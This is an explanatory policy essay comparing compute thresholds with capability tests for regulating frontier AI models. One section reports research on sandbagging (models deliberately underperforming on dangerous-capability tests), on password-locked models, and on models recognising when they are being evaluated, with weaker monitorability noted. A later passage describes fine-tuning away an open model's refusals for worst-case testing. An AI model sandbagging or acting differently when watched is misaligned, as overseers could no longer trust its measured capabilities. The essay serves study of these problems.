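Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests. This similarity was enough for Anthropic to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too. The individual scores probably had little influence. Even if Opus 5.5 had scored 0.75 on the virology tasks, Anthropic would have been very unlikely to remove safeguards it had already applied to a similar model. Continuing to assume that new models have reached CB-1 is cautious and requires little extra work from Anthropic because the safeguards already exist.

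### The higher threshold and Mythos 5.2

Whether a model has reached CB-2 has been harder to decide for some time. In June, Anthropic (2026) said its judgement that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold was much less clear than for earlier models. According to its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has also updated the threshold for novel weapons since its previous risk report, so its past decisions may not all have used the same definition.

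The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. The crop exercise gave some evidence that a model can replace a specialist. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists could largely overcome the gap in expertise in this scenario.

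However, no expert had rated any model as comparable to a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent with it and produced plans that reviewers considered only marginally feasible. The model rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. Anthropic gave these weaknesses more weight than the crop results. That seems reasonable, because matching a plant disease specialist for two days doesn't show that a microbiologist could design a new weapon, which few people in the world could do.

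Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same conclusion about it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results for Mythos 5.2, which came next. Participants worked for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

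By the last measure, the model's contribution had nearly doubled in seven weeks. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team with bacteriophage expertise wrote the best one. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overstating the originality of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed CB-2.

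That decision seems to have been based on the low feasibility scores and the descriptions of poor judgement, not on the estimate of working days, which rose the most. Mowshowitz agrees with the outcome but describes the method as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The question is fair, because a developer that doesn't say in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold can explain away each modest improvement. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

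Some of the low feasibility scores may also reflect incomplete elicitation. The teams reported significant operational trouble, some of which came from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model. The decision is probably still right, because working tools wouldn't fix the model's poor sense of what is original or important. But a low score was central to the evidence, and low scores are difficult to interpret.

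### What no success in 50 attempts rules out

Suppose a model fails a task 50 times out of 50. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that the test can't exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the model could still succeed about 6% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts, a common shortcut, also gives 6%. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and one in a thousand takes 2,995.

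Whether a 6% success rate matters depends on how many times a user can try. At that rate, someone who made another 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even if a test produces no successes, the model may still be almost certain to succeed for a user who keeps trying.

The attempts are also rarely independent. If the 50 attempts were five tries at each of ten tasks, and the model always failed or always succeeded at a given task, the test would provide only ten independent results. The upper limit would then be about 26%. Samples of expert ratings are even smaller. None of the three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 the top rating for its help. Even if they were a random sample of such experts, that result couldn't rule out the possibility that 63% of all such experts would have given the top rating.

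These limits account only for chance. They apply to the snapshot, tools and budget that the testers used, and the same model may have a different success rate with a better search tool or ten times as many tokens. Testers also have limited time. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, which leaves little opportunity to find out why a model failed.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, unless it cheated or had already seen the answer, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out.

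### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because someone trained it to, or because it had learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions or retraining. Giving the model more attempts might not reveal the capability, since it could fail all of them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team tried to identify the sandbagging models by studying the models' answers, examining their internal workings or training them further, but could not reliably tell them from the ordinary ones. Studying the answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

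Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. However, it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much to a regulator, because the rule should probably cover any model that a small amount of fine-tuning makes dangerous, whether the ability was hidden or just badly elicited.

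In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover everything the model could do. Reinforcement learning often worked too when the researchers had no demonstrations but could grade the answers. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations aren't available, for instance because the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write them.

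This is roughly the situation with CB-2. Very few people could demonstrate the design of a new biological agent, and nobody should produce worked examples. No automatic grader can tell whether a design would work. Fine-tuning is a much better check on virology questions with known answers, which matter mostly for CB-1, than on the abilities that Anthropic now finds hardest to judge. Both studies also used models that researchers had trained to underperform. A model that learned to underperform by itself during ordinary training might respond differently to fine-tuning.

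### Models that recognise a test

To underperform on tests but not in ordinary use, a model has to be able to tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability by asking models to estimate how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The prompts and transcripts came from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use.

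The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of a model acting as an agent, using tools over many steps. This is unfortunate for testers, because many of the most informative capability tests have that form.

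Gemini 2.5 Pro is old by now, and the question it was given drew its attention to the issue. A model might recognise a test when asked but not consider the possibility unprompted. Anthropic looked for unprompted suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, it found signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test, including cases where the model's output did not mention this. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and lists this as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

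A model that recognises it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. If the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching, the result of a behaviour test is wrong. In a capability test, the model may still try to get the right answer, and the score is misleading only if the model also has some reason to do badly.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the company also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which it takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testers can also look for inconsistencies. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training, so testers would notice if the final version did much worse than an earlier one, but not if the model had underperformed by the same amount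 in every snapshot.

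## Why do capability results follow risk more closely than compute does?

A capability test examines the model itself, though it can miss some of what the model can do. Training compute is only the amount of arithmetic used to train it. To judge harm from compute, a regulator has to assume that more compute gave the model a lower pretraining loss, that the lower loss made it more capable, and that greater capability makes it more dangerous. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because none of these relationships is exact.

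A capability test replaces the first two assumptions with a measurement but still relies on the third. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the three relationships has a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the sign, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If the errors are independent, the correlations multiply, so the correlation with risk is about 0.51 for compute (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.8 for capability.

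But test scores measure capability imperfectly. In this example, if the correlation between the score and the model's true capability fell below 0.64, the score would predict risk less well than compute does. The case for testing therefore depends on how weakly compute now predicts capability and on how well the tests measure it.

### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this loss over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 20% would have a loss of about 1.61.

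Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate this average to the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. A simple version is:

loss = floor + k / compute^b

The floor is the part of language that no model can predict, and k and b are constants. In a fit that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, b is about 0.15 for a developer who balances model size and data well. Ten times as much compute then removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss takes roughly 100 times as much compute. The curve is smooth enough for developers to forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones.

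But a scaling law describes one way of training, and a better method improves performance at any given amount of compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used about as much compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and beat it on most of DeepMind's tests. Better data can have a similar effect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer, mentions removing duplicates and discarding poor examples as ways to improve a model without more compute.

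Researchers summarise such improvements by how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement halves every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold. The three are close but don't measure quite the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, worked from the prices of open models and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware.

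At a rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 30-fold since October 2023, when President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer could now match the performance that 10^26 operations would have achieved then with about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold.

This average may not apply to a particular model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Estimates from small experiments could therefore understate the gains near the legal thresholds.

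Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish enough detail about training to estimate the compute used. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its reasoning models, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If reinforcement learning added compute in the same proportion as it did for R1-Zero, the total would be about 4 × 10^24. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. So R1 was near the frontier of its time but well below both legal thresholds. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining.

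Learning from the outputs of larger closed models, whose compute the official count leaves out, can't fully explain why open models do well. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum post about published training recipes, gives an example of a tenfold or greater efficiency gain on a common-sense test without such learning (distillation) or synthetic data. It attributes about a twofold gain to one improvement, a new procedure for adjusting the parameters.

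### From loss to capability

Loss is a poor measure of what a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

OpenAI recently published the losses of many of its models, and Anthropic has scored the same models on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, gives both sets of figures:

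| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored below both o1 and o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scores 179.4.

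Training compute doesn't track capability gains well, even when the count includes reinforcement learning. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, o1 scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute.

Loss can also improve faster than capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The measure of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers don't agree on why. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and better prediction of that code may not carry over evenly to other work.

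Changes in training method can also alter the pace. In a recent entry in the running series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning, while the more common explanation is that AI had begun to help with the research.

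Some abilities also appear suddenly because a task requires many correct steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 67% of the time. That modest improvement per step might barely change the model's loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. On some tasks, larger models even did worse than smaller ones, though Heim and Koessler note that further scaling reversed some of those results.

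Users can also make a model more capable after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the examples of having a model reason at length, generate many answers and keep the best, or look up documents. None of these methods changes the training compute, but a capability test can capture the gains if testers use the same methods and have a realistic budget.

### From capability to risk

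How much harm a model will do depends on more than its test score. A model that finds software flaws is more useful to attackers if they get it first than if the people who maintain the software have had several months to fix the software, even though the model's score is the same in both cases. Heim and Koessler list this balance between attack and defence among the factors that determine risk.

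Greater capability can reduce some risks. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. But people rely on it more heavily, so the remaining mistakes matter more. Heim and Koessler said in 2024 that nobody had the data to tell which effect was larger.

Compute thresholds have all the same problems, because compute relates to risk mainly through capability. A regulator who uses a compute figure instead of a test result still faces uncertainty about attackers and defences.

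### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

The strongest evidence that compute has become a less reliable guide to capability is a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on 4 December 2026. He said that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, and that many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms.

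*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the compute figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If it covered only pretraining, a model just under 10^26 might be well over that threshold once its reinforcement learning was added. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission would generally count.

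Outsiders also can't tell from the word "most" which models are meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. If so, Anthropic's best models of 2026 were still above it. "Considerably less" is also vague, since it fits both a model at 5 × 10^25 and one at 5 × 10^24, and only the second would be below the EU threshold.

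Even on the cautious reading, training compute is lower than the old trend would suggest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year, they would have reached about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. A frontier Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than a sixth of that.

Kaplan expects the gap to widen. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Both views can be right because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods, but the legal count for the final model leaves out the failed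 experiments. A company's total compute may therefore remain a good guide to what it can build, even as the compute counted for each model becomes less informative.

Anthropic has some interest in how people read the disclosure, since it makes the company look efficient. But the disclosure also supports a rule that would restrict Anthropic more tightly. Since June, the company has called for a threshold of 10^25, which it expects would affect it more than most other developers.

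### Can a crude measure still select the right models?

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Cohere argues that a model's capability depends on its data, fine-tuning and design as well as on compute. It also argues that capability alone doesn't determine risk, because harm also depends on what was in the training data, how much safety work the developer did and where people use the model. Thresholds work well in other fields when there is good evidence linking the measured quantity to harm, as there is for low birth weight. Cohere thinks such evidence is missing for compute. It warns that developers may game the thresholds and that regulators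 may concentrate on models no riskier than those they ignore.

Cohere gives the example of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which it says performs worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to compute thresholds because it uses parameter counts rather than training compute. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so their training took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fivefold difference rather than a 22-fold one. Still, the model that reportedly performs worse used more compute, and Meta released Llama 3 8B only seven months after Falcon.

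Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a poor guide to risk, but argue that crossing a compute threshold should trigger only light, reversible requirements, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, while more burdensome restrictions should depend on a better measure. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, even though a large audience doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

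That is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, but it is less helpful for dangerous models below it. In 2024 it was reasonable to think there would be few of these. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer couldn't cut compute without losing capability unless its algorithms improved, and they expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual. But algorithms improved about tenfold in two years by the usual estimates, and reasoning training raised scores quickly with little extra compute.

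So the reply no longer works for a threshold of 10^26, which misses some models at or near the frontier. It still works fairly well for 10^25. Strong models such as R1 can fall below that threshold too, but probably far fewer do. The extra work for regulators also seems manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, so the lower threshold would roughly double the number to examine.

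A lower threshold will also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes prepared at the governor's request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that governments be able to change what a threshold measures as well as update the number.

### A laboratory trial of AI help

The weakness of compute doesn't prove that capability tests are good. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best checks on such tests, a randomised trial run in a working laboratory in the summer of 2025.

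The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use ordinary websites and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the websites.

Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to use from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

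Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect either. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. By a rough calculation, a trial this size would miss a true doubling more than half the time.

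Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect. They did this analysis after the trial because so few participants had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

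Most people would have expected a bigger effect based on benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But those tests don't measure manual skills, or whether a novice can get a correct answer from a model and act on it. For the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

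The result is also old by AI standards. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time of the trial, scores 149 on Anthropic's index, about 30 points below Fable 5.2. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4o and o3, so the trial can't show that today's models would give novices little help.

There is a similar gap between tests and practice in other fields. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of task that models can complete with 80% success with estimates from companies' own work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some difference is expected because real projects are messier than test tasks, but a factor of 30 or 40 is a lot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are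 also becoming harder to measure.

These findings are mainly evidence against relying on benchmarks alone. The trial was also a capability evaluation, and it suited this purpose better than benchmarks because it measured what novices could do with the models. A regulator who knew only the models' training compute could not have told whether they could help someone grow a virus or only answer questions about virology.

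### Dangers that nobody has tested for

A capability test covers only a danger that somebody has thought of and found a way to test. Developers have concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that was unusually good at manipulating financial markets could pass all of those tests without anyone noticing that ability. Its training compute would be just as high as if it were good at designing viruses. In the invented example with correlations of 0.8, compute still has a correlation of 0.51 with risk when there is no test for the danger.

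A high compute figure can justify examining a model closely before anyone knows what to look for. The EU originally set its threshold partly for this reason. Cohere quotes the Commission's explanation that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above the threshold well enough.

However, compute gives a general warning only for large, general models. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous with far less compute, which is why President Biden's order set a much lower threshold for such models. The drafters could set it only because they had already thought of that danger. Broad capability scores might also give a general warning, since many abilities tend to improve together, but developers can't measure them before the model exists.

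A well-run capability test is a better guide than training compute to the biological and cyber risks that current policies name, and its advantage has grown as training has become more efficient. A benchmark score alone is less reliable, especially when the harm depends on what people do in the physical world. High training compute is still a reasonable ground for suspecting dangers that no one has identified, as long as the threshold is low enough to include the models that matter.

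## When can each measure be taken, and what does later fine-tuning change?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, often months before there is a model to test for capabilities. A capability test's result applies only to the model version, tools and budget that the testers used.

| Stage | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimate from planned size and data | Forecast from earlier models |
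| Pretraining | Running total | Rough tests of unfinished snapshots |
| Post-training | Total rises by a little or a lot | First realistic tests, with tools |
| Internal use | Known, unless training continues | Full tests, plus evidence from employees' work |
| Release | Known | Tests of the release version, and of modified versions if anyone can download it |
| Modification by others | Original total plus any new training | Earlier results may no longer apply |

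The early compute figure is most useful for security. A thief can copy a model as soon as its parameters exist, so protection that starts after the final tests may start too late. President Biden's order therefore covered both planned and ongoing training. The EU's AI Act gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold or the developer knows it will. Heim and Koessler would let a company relax its security if later tests show the model is safe enough.

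Developers can also forecast capability at the planning stage, but with much less confidence than they can forecast compute, which they choose themselves. They have to discover what the model learns from that compute and guess what they or others will do to the model after pretraining.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements made after pretraining, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the improvement does.

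To calculate it, start with a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its score. Add the enhancement and measure the score again. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

In one case, an AI system generated many solutions to a maths problem and a second model, the verifier, chose among them. Training the verifier on human marks for each step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much pretraining compute had raised accuracy by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If each extra point takes the same multiple of compute, marking each step improved accuracy as much as using about 8 times (200^(8/20)) as much pretraining compute would.

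Usually the published data allowed only a lower limit. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools were worth more than a factor of 20 on those tests. These are some of the estimates from Davidson and colleagues:

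| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software for programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
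| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance by as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some by as much as an increase of more than 20 times. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

It is easy to read too much into these factors. Extra pretraining improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A very large factor can also mean that scaling barely helps on that particular test. Davidson and colleagues fitted a trend line to the few available results for one maths benchmark and estimated that fine-tuning plus a vote among many answers was worth a factor of 1.2 million. They considered some estimates of this kind implausible. For web browsing, the factor is meaningless,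 because no amount of pretraining lets a model browse without a browser. When several enhancements are combined, their gains probably don't multiply in full. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the overall picture.

### A model at half the EU threshold

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. If a later enhancement improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model will perform like an unenhanced model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the tasks the enhancement helps with. If the factor is 20, it will perform on those tasks like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

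Fine-tuning hardly changes the official compute count. If it took 1% as much compute as pretraining, the total is 5.05 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's, at one-fifth of pretraining compute, would bring the total only to 6 × 10^24. The model is still legally below the threshold, although it performs like one trained with 2.5 to 10 times the threshold compute.

This somewhat overstates the problem, because the comparison is with an unenhanced model, which hardly anyone uses. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator should choose a threshold by looking at finished systems such as ChatGPT. A threshold chosen that way already allows for the enhancements of its time, so only later ones make it out of date. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, those are the enhancements developed since about 2023, including reasoning training, which is probably the largest improvement of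 this kind.

### Did enhancements let models skip a generation?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected enhancements to keep improving gradually. They thought an enhanced model was unlikely to "leapfrog" others or "skip multiple generations" of scaling, and so match models pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also noted that some enhancements work better on larger models, which would help those models keep their lead.

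A factor of 5 to 20 fits that expectation. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, the factor equals between one and two years of growth. Reasoning training is a harder test of the expectation. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1 outscored GPT-4.5 by 5.5 points and o3 outscored it by 12, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, its reasoning training added more to its score than all the improvement in pretraining between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have. The gain was also broader than Toolformer's, because the index combines many benchmarks.

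That looks like skipping one generation, though not several. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures that would show whether the gap was "orders of magnitude". Heim and Koessler's prediction may therefore be correct as worded, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that a compute threshold would become outdated slowly.

Their claim about how models rank in capability was better supported. Once all the leading developers use reasoning training, a developer with more compute can still expect to have more capable models. But the legal thresholds are fixed numbers. If every model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP becomes much more capable, a threshold meant to exempt harmless models starts to exempt some dangerous ones, even if larger models are still better.

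### Compute used after training

Users can make a model more capable by using more compute on each problem. In one case that Davidson and colleagues describe, a small version of AlphaCode, a programming model, made a million attempts at each problem and beat a larger version that made 1,000. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a model that answers in one pass needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a capability, while one that reasons longer or samples many answers needs only 10^24 FLOP. Ansari also cites a list of four ways to build a frontier model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using a lot of inference compute. The last requires no extra training.

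Adding inference compute to the legal total wouldn't solve this. The mixture-of-experts model discussed earlier has 32 billion active parameters and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Generating a million tokens with it takes about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP. A dangerous user who made a thousand attempts of that length would use 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.002% of the pretraining compute, which is too little to affect the total meaningfully. Inference compute is better accounted for in the capability test, by giving the model as much of it as a serious attacker would.

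### Which version should testers use?

A raw pretrained model is available earliest and hasn't learned to refuse requests, but it follows instructions and uses tools badly, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. Testing snapshots during training can alert a developer while there is still time to tighten security, but it is less useful now that so much of the improvement comes late. A developer that stopped testing GPT-4o's underlying model when pretraining ended would have missed the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3.

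Most customers will use the release version. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, testing that version, along with the "helpful-only" tests described earlier, covers most of the capabilities a misuser can reach. But if the developer publishes the weights, a misuser can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so testers have to do the same.

OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 with its open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before releasing it.

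They imagined a misuser with technical skill, good reinforcement-learning software, specialist data and at least $1 million of chip time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At the optimistic price that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $1 million bought about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be 14% of the training compute of a 10^25 FLOP model, well under the one-third at which the EU treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider.

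The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by o3. For hacking, they gave it 264 competition puzzles, a terminal and standard security tools.

### What the worst-case test found

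The release version of the model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew. After fine-tuning, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

The fine-tuned model was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after extra training on that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. The two models scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

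Hacking ability barely improved. Removing refusals made no difference because the original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent. In simulated networks, neither the gpt-oss versions nor o3 completed any exercise without hints.

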